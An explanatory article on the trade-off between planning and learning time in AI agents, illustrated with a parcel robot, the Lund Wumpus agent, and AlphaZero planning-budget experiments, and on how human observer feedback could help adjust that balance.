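# How human feedback can adjust the time an AI agent spends planning and learning

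## Planning, learning and the role of an observer

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. A chess program is an agent, and so is a language model that edits files on someone's computer. Every agent has limited time to divide between planning, learning and acting, and time spent on one is mostly unavailable for the others. Planning means working out the consequences of what the agent already believes before it does anything. Learning means changing its beliefs, its habits or its estimates of what is worth doing, based on experience. Acting means changing the world outside the agent, such as by driving down a corridor or sending a message.

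Designers usually decide in advance how an agent divides its time between planning and learning. Some agents instead reason for themselves about which computations are worth doing, which researchers call metareasoning. A person who only watches the agent work may also notice that it stalls, rushes or keeps repeating a mistake, and may respond by giving a rating, correcting it or turning a dial.

### A delivery robot in a half-known building

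A robot that delivers parcels in an office building might have a map based on the architect's drawings. The map shows the corridors and doors correctly, but not which doors the caretaker locks at six. One evening, the robot has to take a parcel to the third floor. Before it moves, it plans by comparing two routes on the map, and it chooses the one through the east corridor because it is shorter. It then acts by driving that route, and finds a locked door at the end of the corridor. If it stores that fact and avoids the door when it plans the next evening, it has learned.

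Planning could not have revealed the lock, because the map did not contain it. *CMAX++* (2020), a paper on robots that plan with inaccurate models, reports a clear example of this problem. A mobile robot drove laps around a track with icy patches, but its planner used a model of the track without ice, so the robot could find the ice only by driving onto it. Its success then depended on how it used what it found. An older method, CMAX, penalizes a move once its outcome has differed from the prediction, so the planner avoids that move. Inside an icy patch, this penalized every way out and the robot got stuck, completing 200 laps in only 2 of 10 runs. The newer method applied a different rule to the same kind of experience and completed 200 laps in all 10 runs, although its early laps were less efficient.

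*Learning and Planning for Temporally Extended Tasks in Unknown Environments* (2021) describes an experiment closer to the parcel robot example. The experimenters sent a Toyota service robot with a panoramic camera to deliver a package and a document to two people in rooms off a hallway, where only occupied rooms had their lights on. The comparison planner entered the nearest room, lit or not. A planner that had already learned what lights mean, from data gathered in a different environment, went to the lit rooms first, and its average cost per trial was 36.6% lower. The test was small, with five trials for each planner, and lights are seldom such a reliable sign of occupancy in real offices. Still, the earlier learning led to better plans in the new environment.

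Planning also competes with learning by reducing the number of moves an agent can make. Suppose the parcel robot has an hour, and each move takes 20 seconds to carry out. If it plans for 10 seconds before each move, it makes 120 moves in the hour; if it plans for 40, it makes 60. The robot can learn something about the building from every move, so the longer plans halve its experience as well as the distance it covers. An agent's planning budget is the time or computation it may spend planning before each action. In *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow*, Moerland, Deichler and colleagues (2020) found that the best budget lies between the extremes.

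The robot also cannot do all its planning in advance. *Conditional Partial Plans for Rational Situated Agents* (Nowaczyk, 2008) gives the example of driving home from work. Many traffic accidents could happen on the way, and a driver who prepared for hundreds of them would never leave the car park. Nowaczyk's agents therefore make partial plans, short enough to compute in reasonable time, and plan again when they have seen more. However, an agent cannot be sure that a partial plan leads towards the goal unless it extends the plan into a complete one.

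### Deduction and induction

*Learning of Agents with Limited Resources* (Nowaczyk, 2005) had already described planning and learning in terms of logic. It argued that an agent should reason deductively from what it knows, learn inductively from its own history, and allow for the time that reasoning and acting take. Deduction draws conclusions that must be true if the premises are. For example, a robot with a correct map can deduce that the east route is 40 metres shorter without looking at the building again. Induction generalises from observed cases, so its conclusions may be false. If the door was locked on three evenings, the robot can infer that it is probably locked every evening, but the door may be left unlocked when the caretaker is on holiday.

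The labels are too loose to rely on. Many planners sample a few possible futures and estimate which action does best, which doesn't prove that the action is best. Learning need not generalise either; a robot may simply record that one door is locked. Some programs also learn from their own planning. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, searches ahead from a position and then trains its neural network on the result, turning deductions into habits. Planning still differs from learning in that it works out what the agent's present beliefs imply, while learning changes the beliefs, estimates or habits the agent will start with next time.

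These terms apply even more loosely to language models. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text resembles deduction because it proceeds in steps from the request and from what the model learned in training. But the model generates each step as text, and nothing in the process guarantees that a step follows from the one before. Learning happens mostly in training, when the developer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In ordinary use, the parameters stay fixed however long the model reasons.

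Some agents get around this by keeping notes. In *RobotUse* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026), a language model controlled a robot by choosing targets and poses, while conventional software computed the motions. Between attempts, a separate component reviewed the record and edited a written playbook of what had worked, under which conditions, and what to try differently. The playbook changed the agent's later decisions without changing the model's parameters. For their comparison on a real robot arm, Lee and colleagues froze the playbook after a learning phase, so the agent did not learn during the scored attempts.

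### When to plan, and for how long

The choices about time are easiest to state in reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A reward is a number the agent receives after an action, and the agent tries to maximize the total over time. The parcel robot might gain 10 points for a delivery and lose 1 for each minute it takes, so a six-minute delivery is worth 4 points.

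In this field, a model is anything that lets the agent predict the result of an action without taking it, such as the robot's map. (The "model" in "language model" has a different meaning.) Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, define a model by whether the agent can go back after trying an action. On the map, the robot can try the east corridor, return to the start and try the west corridor, as often as it likes, but in the building it has to continue from wherever it ends up. They also distinguish planning from reinforcement learning by whether the solution is kept. A planner typically solves the current situation and then discards the solution, whereas a reinforcement learner stores a solution that covers every situation. Model-based reinforcement learning uses a model and also stores such a solution.

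To set the budget, the designers have to decide how much real experience the agent should have before it starts to plan, and how long it should plan each time.

Existing programs differ widely in when they start planning or learning. Dyna, a design from 1990, plans after every real step. PILCO, a later method, collects entire episodes (complete attempts at the task) before it works out a new solution. In batch reinforcement learning, the agent gets one fixed set of recorded experience and cannot collect more.

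The amount of planning between real steps varies greatly. Dyna simulates up to 100 single steps between one real step and the next. Before each move, AlphaGo Zero follows 1,600 lines of play to a depth of about 200 moves each, which Moerland and colleagues count as roughly 320,000 uses of its model. This count excludes the computation needed to run AlphaGo Zero's neural network during the search.

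When an agent has to learn its model as it acts, it is hard to decide how much it should plan at first. Its early estimates are poor, which seems to be a reason to plan more, but its early model is close to random, so long plans are unreliable. A parcel robot, for example, would waste its first morning if it spent that time perfecting routes through doors it had never tried.

### Exploration is a different choice

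The trade-off between planning and learning differs from reinforcement learning's familiar dilemma of exploration versus exploitation. The first concerns how the agent spends its time, and the second concerns which action it takes. The robot exploits if it uses the east corridor, which reliably takes four minutes, and explores if it tries an unfamiliar passage behind the canteen, which might take three minutes or turn out to be a dead end. The two choices can vary independently. The robot can compute for ten minutes and then take the usual corridor, or set off at once into the passage.

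Exploration gives an agent experience to learn from, and an action can sometimes replace a long computation. Nowaczyk (2006), in *Learning and Planning of Situated Resource Bounded Agents*, observes that an agent may find it easier to test a statement in its environment than to prove it. For example, it can push a door to find out whether it is locked. The paper also compares the agent's wish to win the current game, and its need to gather general knowledge for later ones, with exploitation and exploration. This comparison fits the choice of moves, but it does not determine how long the agent should think before each one.

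Planning alone can work against exploration. If builders cut a doorway through a wall that the map shows as solid, every plan based on the map will go around the wall, and more time spent planning will only refine the detour.

### What an observer can change

Nowaczyk pointed out in 2005 that it is hard to decide when deduction has stopped giving satisfactory results, and that neither the number of inference steps nor the elapsed time is a good enough measure. Any division of time between planning and learning faces this difficulty. An observer, a person outside the agent who watches its behaviour and can respond to it, might help, since people tend to have a fair idea of when a wait has gone on too long.

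The observer can influence the agent in four ways. Outcome feedback is a judgement of the result only, such as two stars out of five for a delivery. Process feedback is a judgement of how the agent reached the result, including how long it thought. For example, the recipient complains that the robot stood by the lift for two minutes, or the caretaker turns it back from a corridor. Implicit feedback is behaviour that someone interprets as a judgement. If the staff on the third floor start fetching their own parcels, the building manager may take this, perhaps wrongly, as a judgement of the robot. Direct setting means a person fixes the planning budget, say at ten seconds per move, without judging any result.

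In their 2009 position paper *Encoding Intelligent Agents for Uncertain, Unknown, and Dynamic Tasks*, Crandall, Goodrich and Lin classify human help by when it arrives. A user can help configure the agent, take part in its planning and acting, reward it, and help update its estimates. Outcome feedback belongs to the reward stage and direct setting to configuration, though a user may return to configuration later. Process feedback can come earlier than a rating would, since a user might question a plan before the agent carries it out, or take over the controls for a while. Implicit feedback has no obvious place in the scheme, which assumes that the user means to teach.

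Crandall and colleagues expected such help to make agents competent sooner, but they called the claim unproven, and they built the agent in their case study the conventional way, by long trial and error. They also warned that the human will not always be right, and suggested that the agent keep what it learns from a person during planning separate from what it learns from its own experience.

Most feedback concerns what the agent did. Whether it also changes how long the agent thinks depends on the agent's design. Suppose a robot takes six minutes to deliver a parcel, including two minutes standing still to plan, and the recipient gives it two stars. The rating alone isn't enough to determine what should change. The robot may have planned too long, in which case it needs a smaller planning budget, or it may have planned too little and picked a poor route, in which case it needs a larger one.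 Its map may be out of date, which calls for more learning. Or a crowd at the lift may have held it up, in which case nothing needs to change.

A simple reinforcement learner would attach the low score to the moves it had made. Next time it would stand still for the same two minutes and then avoid the east corridor. For the score to affect planning time, the agent has to choose how long to plan, keep a separate value estimate for that choice, and try different lengths on similar deliveries to compare them. The definition of the reward also matters. A robot that loses a point for every minute that passes will lose 2 points for two minutes of planning, but if it loses points only for minutes spent moving, it has no reason to stop planning.

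An observer may also judge a method too early. On the icy track in *CMAX++*, an observer who scored only the first few laps would have preferred the method that later left the robot stuck.

An observer can use process feedback to identify a fault directly, but only if they can see it. For example, someone watching from the hallway can't tell whether a robot is planning or waiting for the lift.

Setting planning time directly is the surest way to change it, because the agent doesn't have to infer anything. This may also shift time towards learning unintentionally. In the hour of deliveries above, cutting planning from 40 seconds to 10 doubled the number of moves, and so doubled the experience the robot could learn from. But a fixed budget gives the robot no information about when planning for longer would help. It will get the same ten seconds for the route it drives every day as it does on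 a morning when a burst pipe has closed half of the third floor.

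## A logic-based agent that plays the Wumpus game

From 2005 to 2008, Sławomir Nowaczyk and Jacek Malec, computer scientists at Lund University in Sweden, developed an agent intended to decide for itself when it had thought enough. It plans by deduction, learns by induction, and tracks how long its reasoning takes. In the doctoral thesis *Conditional Partial Plans for Rational Situated Agents Capable of Deductive Reasoning*, Nowaczyk (2008) suggested that an outside observer could help the agent divide its time between deduction and induction by giving feedback on its performance. The suggestion is one sentence in the chapter on future work, and none of the thesis's experiments tested it. But the agent's world is small enough that one can trace exactly why the agent lost a game and consider whether an observer could have identified the reason.

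### The game and the agent's plans

Wumpus is a textbook game for testing agents. It takes place on a square board with lettered columns and numbered rows, as in chess. A monster, the Wumpus, hides on one square. The player moves one square at a time, never diagonally, and notices a smell on any square next to the monster. In the Lund version, the player wins by working out where the Wumpus is and loses by stepping onto its square.

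Much of the game is simple deduction. If the player starts on a1 and smells nothing, the Wumpus can't be on a2 or b1, so both are safe to enter. *Knowledge Representation for Learning How to Evaluate Partial Plans* (Nowaczyk, 2007) reports that on a three-by-three board, a complete plan covering every possible position of the Wumpus has 13 steps. That is manageable, but the number of steps grows very fast with a larger board or slightly more complicated rules.

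The agent therefore makes partial plans. They are also conditional, so a later move can depend on what the agent observes on the way. For example, it can plan to go to a2, then return to a1 if a2 smells or continue to b2 if it doesn't. The conditions also make plans easier to judge. Going to a2 and then to a3 is sensible only if the agent already knows that both squares are safe, which it never does at the start of a game. Going to a2, and on to a3 only if a2 doesn't smell, is a reasonable opening in any game that starts on a clear a1, so an agent that learns from experience can reuse that judgement.

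In *An Architecture for Resource Bounded Agents*, Nowaczyk and Malec (2007) divide the agent into four modules. The Planner proposes partial plans. The Deductor works out each plan's consequences, including what the agent would know afterwards. The Actor supervises the deduction, picks a plan and carries it out. After the game, the Learner looks for general rules in the record of what happened, so that the other modules can do better next time.

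### How the agent notices its own thinking time

Standard logic has no clock. A conclusion follows from its premises whether or not anyone has derived it, so an agent modelled in this way believes everything that its beliefs imply, immediately. Real agents take time to reach their conclusions, and the Lund agent uses a formalism that takes this into account. Elgot-Drapkin, Kraus and colleagues, in *Active Logics*, a technical report from 1999, treat reasoning as a process in which the set of beliefs changes from one step to the next. Each belief carries a time-stamp, the number of the step at which the agent derived it. The basic rule of inference then looks like this:

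- at step i, the agent believes A, and believes that A implies B;
- at step i + 1, it also believes B.

A second rule works as the clock. If the agent believes at step i that the time is i, it believes at step i + 1 that the time is i + 1.

Suppose the agent reaches b2 at step 40 and notices a smell. At step 41 it concludes that the Wumpus is on a neighbouring square. By step 43 it has ruled out the neighbours it already knew to be safe, which leaves b3 and c2. It also believes the time is now 43, so it can conclude that it has spent three steps on the question. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues give the everyday example of someone who has worked on a chore for 15 minutes without finishing. That person may think of giving up, which makes sense only because the 15 minutes have really passed.

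Active Logic also lets the agent drop a belief, or hold two contradictory beliefs until it can resolve the contradiction. The Lund agent needs this because the rules it learns by induction may turn out to be false.

The time-stamps record how long the agent has been thinking, but they don't reveal whether the thinking was worthwhile. This was the weak point of the design from the start. In 2005, Nowaczyk described the agent's behaviour as a loop of four steps:

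1. Deduce for as long as this gives satisfactory results.
2. Decide what to learn, then design and carry out an experiment to learn it.
3. Analyse the results and combine them with existing knowledge.
4. Check whether the solution is now satisfactory, and continue if it isn't.

The agent must decide when to leave the first step, and that decision divides its time between planning and learning. It lacks a good measure for this decision, and counting its conclusions wouldn't provide one. In an example from the thesis, an agent that knows that 0 is a number, and that the successor of any number is a number, can derive new facts forever without getting closer to a good move.

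According to Nowaczyk, the Actor should interrupt the Deductor when it has noticed a particularly good plan, when a deadline is close, or when further thought is unlikely to produce anything interesting. Only the last case needs the missing measure. The thesis proposes that the Learner should supply it by learning from experience when deliberation has stopped being useful. Other researchers have pursued this idea with learned stopping rules.

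The program that Nowaczyk actually ran avoided the problem. Its Deductor drew only a limited range of conclusions and was guaranteed to finish, and the Actor waited for it to finish before choosing a plan. The agent learned between games, so planning and learning did not take time from each other. The experiments therefore involved no decision about when to stop deducing, and no balance between planning and learning for an observer to adjust.

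### Learning which plans to ignore

The experiments tested whether learning could reduce the amount of deduction the agent had to do. The Deductor took around 15 hours to analyse a single game on the small board, and it spent much of that time on plans that turned out to be dangerous. If the agent could learn to recognise dangerous plans quickly, it wouldn't have to analyse them.

Nowaczyk recorded three games on a three-by-three board, with the Wumpus on a different square each time. In each game, the agent considered all 134 two-step plans available in the four positions it passed through. A program called PROGOL then received a random selection of these plans, half dangerous and half safe, and searched for a logical rule that would separate them. Nowaczyk varied the number of example plans from 2 to 40 and ran 50 trials with each number.

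PROGOL's results depended heavily on which of the agent's beliefs it received. With all of them, it had too many possible rules to search and didn't reliably find the right one. It also failed with only the facts about smells, although those are enough in principle to define a dangerous plan. When Nowaczyk supplied the Deductor's conclusions about where the Wumpus might be, PROGOL found a completely correct rule from as few as 30 random examples, or from five that a person had chosen well.

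The rule treats a plan as dangerous if its first move enters a square where the Wumpus may be, or if its second move does so after the first square turns out to smell. It doesn't need to cover a second move from a square without a smell, because all its neighbours are safe.

With this rule, the agent could discard dangerous plans without analysing them. The time per game fell from 16.07 hours to 4.41 when the Wumpus was on c2, from 14.72 to 5.52 when it was on a3, and from 15.23 to 7.18 when it was on c1. Nowaczyk and Malec report that this saved up to 70% of the agent's reasoning time. The savings were 62% in the a3 game and 53% in the c1 game, and three games on nine squares are a small basis for a general figure. PROGOL also learned a correct rule from about 30 examples in a second test, a chess ending in which the agent didn't know how the opposing king was allowed to move.

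Planning and learning compete for time, but in this agent they also depended on each other. Induction saved the agent hours of deduction, but it succeeded only because the Deductor had already worked out where the Wumpus might be. If an observer had noticed the 15-hour games and cut deduction to make time for learning, the Learner might have had only the smells to learn from, and it had failed to learn from those alone.

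The labels on the examples came from deduction too. The Deductor proved whether each plan could kill the agent, so PROGOL didn't have to infer this from wins and losses. Nowaczyk also ran preliminary tests in which the agent carried out a plan and observed only whether it survived. Because an agent often survives a dangerous plan by luck, some of these labels were wrong, and PROGOL couldn't handle the errors well enough.

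In one recorded game, the agent got lucky. It had found no smell on a1 or a2 but then found one on b2, so the Wumpus had to be on b3 or c2. The agent moved to b3, survived, and concluded that the Wumpus was on c2. An observer who judged only the result would have approved of the move, even though it could just as easily have ended the game.

### Why thinking time levels off first

In a later experiment, the agent started with no experience and played one game after another. After each game it stored only two plans, a safe one it had carried out and a dangerous one it had rejected, and PROGOL revised the rule. The time the agent needed to decide on an action dropped sharply over the first few games. After four or five games the decision time hardly changed, but the rule kept getting more accurate.

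The agent's thinking time depends on how many plans it discards, while its accuracy depends on which ones. According to Nowaczyk, the early rules already rejected about as many plans as the later ones, but they rejected some good plans and kept some bad ones. Further learning corrected these mistakes without much changing the number of plans rejected. Thinking time therefore levelled off after the fifth game, even though the agent's accuracy kept improving.

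Throwing out a good plan is a worse mistake than letting a bad one through. If the rule lets a bad plan through, the Deductor analyses it, finds the danger and rejects it, so the agent loses only some time. But nothing later in the process brings back a good plan that the rule has thrown out. In the earlier example, the agent is on b2 and the Wumpus is on either b3 or c2. The agent can safely find out which by going back through a2 to a3, which smells only if the Wumpus is on b3. If a faulty rule discards that route, the agent may be left with only plans that kill it or plans that keep it alive but walking in circles, never winning the game.

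PROGOL couldn't take this difference into account, so both mistakes count equally in the accuracy figures. Keeping a bad plan does little harm as long as the Deductor has time to check it, but if someone shortened the deduction, the plan might go unchecked and kill the agent.

Avoiding danger isn't enough to win, so Nowaczyk also had the agent learn which of two safe plans was better. To produce examples, the agent simulated each plan 2,000 times, following it with random safe moves, and compared how long it took to win. With the resulting rule, the agent could tell a plan that would reveal something new from one that only went back over explored ground, but it couldn't rank two useful plans. Even so, it needed noticeably fewer moves per game.

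### What people contributed

People helped this agent in several ways, but they gave it no feedback on how it spent its time. They wrote down the rules of the game. They told PROGOL what kinds of facts a rule could contain, which improved its results considerably. They picked by hand the beliefs that mattered for recognising danger, because PROGOL didn't reliably find the correct rule without that selection. For the chess ending, where about a million billion plans were possible, they wrote the 69 example plans themselves.

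Nowaczyk later automated the choice of relevant beliefs. The program scored beliefs by features such as whether they derived from observations and whether they ended a long chain of inferences. In both games, it chose the same beliefs Nowaczyk had chosen by hand, but according to the thesis, two games are too few to settle how general the method is.

Another experiment comes closer to testing advice from an observer who may be mistaken. Nowaczyk gave the learning program estimates of how relevant each type of fact was, and varied both their correctness and their certainty. Slightly incorrect estimates still helped, and correct estimates helped nearly as much when they were tentative as when they were certain. Wrong estimates with high certainty seriously disrupted the learning. This supports the warning by Crandall and colleagues that human help will not always be right, and suggests that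 an agent should avoid treating advice as certain. However, the estimates came from the experimenter, not from an outside user.

Two other roles for people remained proposals: the observer in the thesis's chapter on future work, and an operator who restores an earlier situation. In 2006, Nowaczyk pointed out that an agent can learn more if it can return to the same position and try something else. This is easy in a simulator. A physical agent might ask an operator to put things back as they were, and the result wouldn't be identical but might be close enough. The operator wouldn't judge the agent, but could help find out why it had failed.

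### Two lost games that look the same

Imagine an observer who can see the agent's moves and the result of each game, but can't smell the Wumpus or follow the agent's reasoning. In two separate games, the agent starts on a1, moves to a2, then to b2, then to b3, where the Wumpus eats it. The observer records the same moves and the same loss. (The games are invented, but the route is the one the agent took in the recorded games.)

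In one game, the Wumpus stayed on b3. The agent smelled nothing on a1 or a2 but noticed a stench on b2. It could have deduced from this that the Wumpus was on b3 or c2 and taken the safe detour to a3, but it moved before it had finished the deduction.

In the other game, the agent smelled nothing on any of the three squares. One of its rules was that the Wumpus never moves, and from this it correctly deduced that the Wumpus was on c1 or c3 and that b3 was safe. Moving to b3 was a clever choice, since a smell there would have shown that the Wumpus was on c3. The Wumpus was on c3, but it moved to b3 at the same moment as the agent.

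| | Wumpus that stays put | Wumpus that moves |
|---|---|---|
| Moves and result | a1, a2, b2, b3; lost | a1, a2, b2, b3; lost |
| Smell on b2 | Yes | No |
| What full deduction gives on b2 | b3 may be fatal | b3 is safe (false) |
| What would help | More planning | Learning that the Wumpus moves |

The false rule is realistic. Nowaczyk assumed in the 2005 formulas that the Wumpus stays put, and the thesis lists an agent that doesn't know the Wumpus can move as a problem for future work. *Deduction and Exploratory Assessment of Partial Plans* (Malec and Nowaczyk, 2005), published in the workshop proceedings edited by Bulitko and Koenig (2005), had left open whether it moves. The paper also points out that a moving Wumpus can trap the agent in a corner, so that the fatal mistake comes one or more steps before the move on which the agent dies.

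If the observer reports only that the agent lost, the agent can't tell whether to spend more time planning or learning. Planning for longer would have saved it from the Wumpus that stayed put. Against the moving one, it would only have derived more consequences from the same false rule, and been no less likely to step onto b3. If the agent spent more time learning instead, it might discover that the Wumpus moves, but if it lost because it planned too hastily, it would be looking for a fact it didn't need.

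The remedies partly overlap, because learning can sometimes make up for too little planning. In 2005, Nowaczyk expected the agent to learn a rule of thumb against entering an unexplored square from one that smells. That rule would have kept it off b3 in the hurried game without any further deduction. No amount of planning, however, could have corrected the false rule.

The operator could tell the two failures apart with a replay, returning the agent to b2 with the beliefs it held just before its last move and letting the Deductor run to the end. The agent doesn't need to carry out the move it then chooses. If it now rejects b3, it had moved too early and needs a larger planning budget. If it chooses b3 again after a complete deduction that the square is safe, one of its beliefs must be wrong, and more planning of the same kind won't help.

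To find out which belief it is, the operator also has to restore the board. The agent goes from b2 back to a2, returns to b2 and smells again. If the Wumpus never moves, b2 must still be free of smell. But from c3 the Wumpus can only move first to b3 or c2, both next to b2, so there is a good chance that the agent now notices a smell. A smell would contradict the rule and give the Learner something to explain. If b2 still doesn't smell, the operator has to repeat the test, because the Wumpus may have stayed where it was or moved away again.

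An observer who could read the agent's reasoning might not need the replay, because the time-stamps would show whether and when the agent had derived anything about b3 before moving there. The observer could then give precise process feedback, such as that the agent had stopped reasoning too soon or that a particular rule was false.

The right division of time between planning and learning may change even after a correct diagnosis. Once the agent has learned that the Wumpus moves, the absence of a smell three moves ago no longer proves that a square is safe. The agent then needs to plan more because it has more possibilities to work through before each move. A hurried agent may also hold a false rule, so that both faults contribute to the same loss, much as several faults overlapped in the coding agent Claude Code.

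## A game-playing program with a fixed total of computing time

The Lund agent learned between games, so its planning and learning never took time from each other. In *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow*, Moerland and colleagues gave a program a fixed total of computing time to divide between the two. They varied how long it planned before each move and compared how well it performed at the end. As far as they knew, nobody had explicitly studied the importance of this trade-off before. The program used a variant of AlphaZero, which DeepMind developed from AlphaGo Zero to play chess and shogi as well as Go.

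### How AlphaZero alternates search and training

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each legal move, according to how promising the move looks, and an estimate of how well the game will turn out. These outputs are the program's habits, since the network computes them at once without looking ahead. The search does the planning. In the version Moerland and colleagues used, the program repeats three steps:

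1. Plan. The program simulates lines of play from the current position, called traces. Each trace runs until it reaches a position the search hasn't examined yet. The network estimates the value of that position, and the search uses the estimate to update the average for every move that led there.
2. Learn. By now the search has tried some moves more often than others. Training shifts the network's probabilities towards these proportions, and its value estimate towards the one the search arrived at.
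3. Act. The program makes a move based on the search, and starts again from the new position.

Other researchers call the traces simulations, rollouts or playouts. The original AlphaZero trains its value estimate on the final result of the game instead of on the search's estimate.

The search has to decide which move to follow at each point of a trace. In the version that Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, describes, it picks the move with the highest value of

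Q + 1.5 × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of visits to the position, and n is the number of times the search has tried the move. The second term is a bonus for moves that look promising but have had little attention. After 16 visits to a position, a move with a probability of 0.2 gets a bonus of 1.2 if the search has never tried it, and 0.3 if it has tried it three times.

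Suppose the network gives two moves equal chances, and a search of eight traces tries one of them six times and the other twice. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards 75% and 25%. In similar positions, the next search starts from these better probabilities and spends more traces on the stronger move.

If the search is very short, the proportions are a poor guide. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) tested MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model, on the video game Ms. Pacman, which has up to 18 actions. With 5 traces per move, the search couldn't try every action even once, and the program did worse than it did with 50 traces.

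Each move yields one new training example, however long the program searches before making it. With a fixed total of computing time, longer searches therefore give better examples but fewer of them, just as the parcel robot got less experience when it planned for longer.

### The best budget was in the middle

Moerland and colleagues ran their program on three simulated control tasks. In CartPole, it moves a cart to keep a pole balanced. In MountainCar, it drives a car back and forth to build enough momentum to reach a flag on a hill. In RaceCar, it steers a car to a ball. The total time for planning, training and acting was 500 seconds for CartPole, 150 minutes for MountainCar and 270 minutes for RaceCar. The researchers repeated each run three times and compared the average reward over the last 15% of the time.

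The best planning budget was 8 traces per move for CartPole and 32 for MountainCar and RaceCar. Much shorter or much longer searches led to worse performance. According to the researchers, more complex problems seem to need a larger budget. MountainCar gives its main reward only at the top of the hill, and RaceCar has more actions to choose from.

The RaceCar runs may help explain why budgets above and below the best one did worse. In 270 minutes, the program completed 750 episodes with 16 traces per move, 332 with 32 traces, and 93 with 128. To gauge its progress, the researchers mapped how certain the network was about its choice of action for each position of the ball. The map after 93 episodes with 128 traces resembled the map after 170 episodes with 32 traces. By this rough comparison, an episode with the longer search taught the network as much as 1.8 episodes with the shorter one,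 but took about 3.6 times as long.

With 16 traces, the network's choices became certain almost everywhere, yet the program scored lower than with 32. The researchers think the network probably trained on unstable results from searches that were too short, and so settled too early on a way of playing that wasn't good enough.

With only three repetitions, the general shape of the curve is more trustworthy than the exact location of its peak. The researchers also chose one set of values for the program's other settings, such as how fast the network learned, and used it for all budgets. To avoid favouring any budget, they chose these values without knowing which one each trial run had used. Tuning the settings separately for each budget might still move the peak.

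A more important limit is that the program had a perfect model of each task. Its simulations showed exactly what would have happened, so it never had to discover facts about its world, such as that a door was locked or that a Wumpus could move. Learning here meant improving its value estimates and habits. Moerland and colleagues chose this setting to find out whether the trade-off exists even when the model is never wrong.

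With a learned model, a longer search can make play worse. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) varied the number of traces MuZero used while playing. More search kept helping in Go and Gomoku, but in a Pac-Man game, performance fell once the search reached thousands of traces, possibly because errors in the predicted values accumulated. The three control tasks also had an exact reward, whereas a person's ratings are an imperfect guide to what the person wants.

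### Later tests on board games

Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. They trained AlphaZero to play Go on a nine-by-nine board, and fixed the total number of simulated moves instead of the time. With a total of 800 million simulated moves, the program can make about 100 million actual moves if it uses 8 traces for each, but only 12.5 million if it uses 64. The table shows how often the trained program beat a fixed opponent.

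| Traces per move | Total of 200 million | Total of 800 million | Total of 4,800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| 4 | 16% | 61% | 85% |
| 8 | 20% | 69% | 86% |
| 16 | 15% | 57% | 89% |
| 32 | 6% | 34% | 83% |
| 64 | 5% | 15% | 72% |

Again, a middle budget was best, but which one depended on the total. Eight traces did best with totals up to 800 million, and 16 did best from 3,200 million upwards. Tuning the budget in short trial runs may therefore give one that is too small for the real run. Too large a budget mattered less in longer runs. With 64 traces, the program was 54 percentage points behind the best setting at 800 million, but only 17 behind at 4,800 million. On the full 19 by 19 board, Ota and colleagues tried 4, 16, 64 and 256 traces, and 16 worked best.

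Some designers increase the number of traces per move during training. *MiniZero* (2023) describes a schedule that does this without using more computation in total. In its example, a constant schedule would use 16 traces per move in each of 300 rounds, while the rising schedule starts with 2 and reaches 200 in the last ten rounds. Braun's chess program, which trained for two and a half days on eight graphics processors, raised its limit in stages from 300 traces per move to 800. Its early games each took less computation, so it could play more of them, and its later games gave an already competent network more to learn from.

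The best budget also depends on what the network is learning. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, pointed out that a whole game produces only one result for learning values, while every search produces an example for learning moves. Value learning therefore benefits from many quick games, and move learning from deep searches. Wu's program KataGo used 600 traces on a random quarter of its turns and 100 on the rest, and learned moves only from the long searches. This mixture averages 225 traces per turn, and it worked better than every fixed budget Wu tried, including 200 and 250. Without it, training to the same strength took about 1.37 times as long.

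Braun tried a similar mixture for chess and dropped it. The short searches used 43% of the planned search effort, but the network didn't learn moves directly from them, and Braun had no evidence that the extra games made up for that lost training. Chess games are shorter than games of Go on a full board, so finished games were already less scarce.

Another of Braun's experiments shows that less planning doesn't always leave more time for learning. A learned rule stopped some searches early, which cut search by about 14%. However, the training cycle became only about 3% faster, and playing strength didn't measurably change. The program played games and trained its network at the same time, so most of the skipped search hadn't been delaying training.

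### Learning without any search

Moerland and colleagues placed ordinary reinforcement learning, which doesn't plan, at the low end of their curve and noted that it is often unstable. More recent methods without planning do much better. Ota and colleagues designed a program called KLENT that learns the value of each move directly. It trains without search, changing how it chooses moves gradually and continuing to try a variety of them. With a total of 800 million simulated moves, KLENT won 89% of its games on the small Go board, compared with 69% for AlphaZero with its best budget. AlphaZero needed four to five times as many simulated moves to catch up.

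*AlphaZero-Inspired Game Learning* (2022) had already found something similar in Othello. After two hours of training, programs that searched during training played worse than one that trained without search, though all searched equally when tested. Search during training helped only when every program got the same number of training games, however long that took, and even then it helped only slightly.

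In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) compared AlphaZero with a program that looks only one move ahead. They used games that have perfect solvers, so they could measure each program's errors exactly. In Connect Four and a small version of Hex, the simpler program learned more accurate values than AlphaZero did with up to 512 traces per move. In direct matches against the 512-trace AlphaZero, it narrowly lost at Connect Four and clearly won at Hex. In Othello and small-board Go, it lost to a program that used 200 traces per move. But when they put the simpler program's values into that program's search, the combination played better than the original program. They suggest that search may matter more for choosing moves during play than for learning values.

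So the peak that Moerland and colleagues found is specific to AlphaZero and closely related programs. If designers can also change the learning method, it may be best not to plan during training. But these results come from board games with limited computing time, and Ota and colleagues don't rule out that search would work better with far more computation.

Developers of language models face a comparable choice, because longer reasoning increases the computing time each training update needs. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports that a single update took about four hours on 256 graphics processors when the average response was around 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Longer responses would have taken too much computing time, so the researchers added further reasoning only after training.

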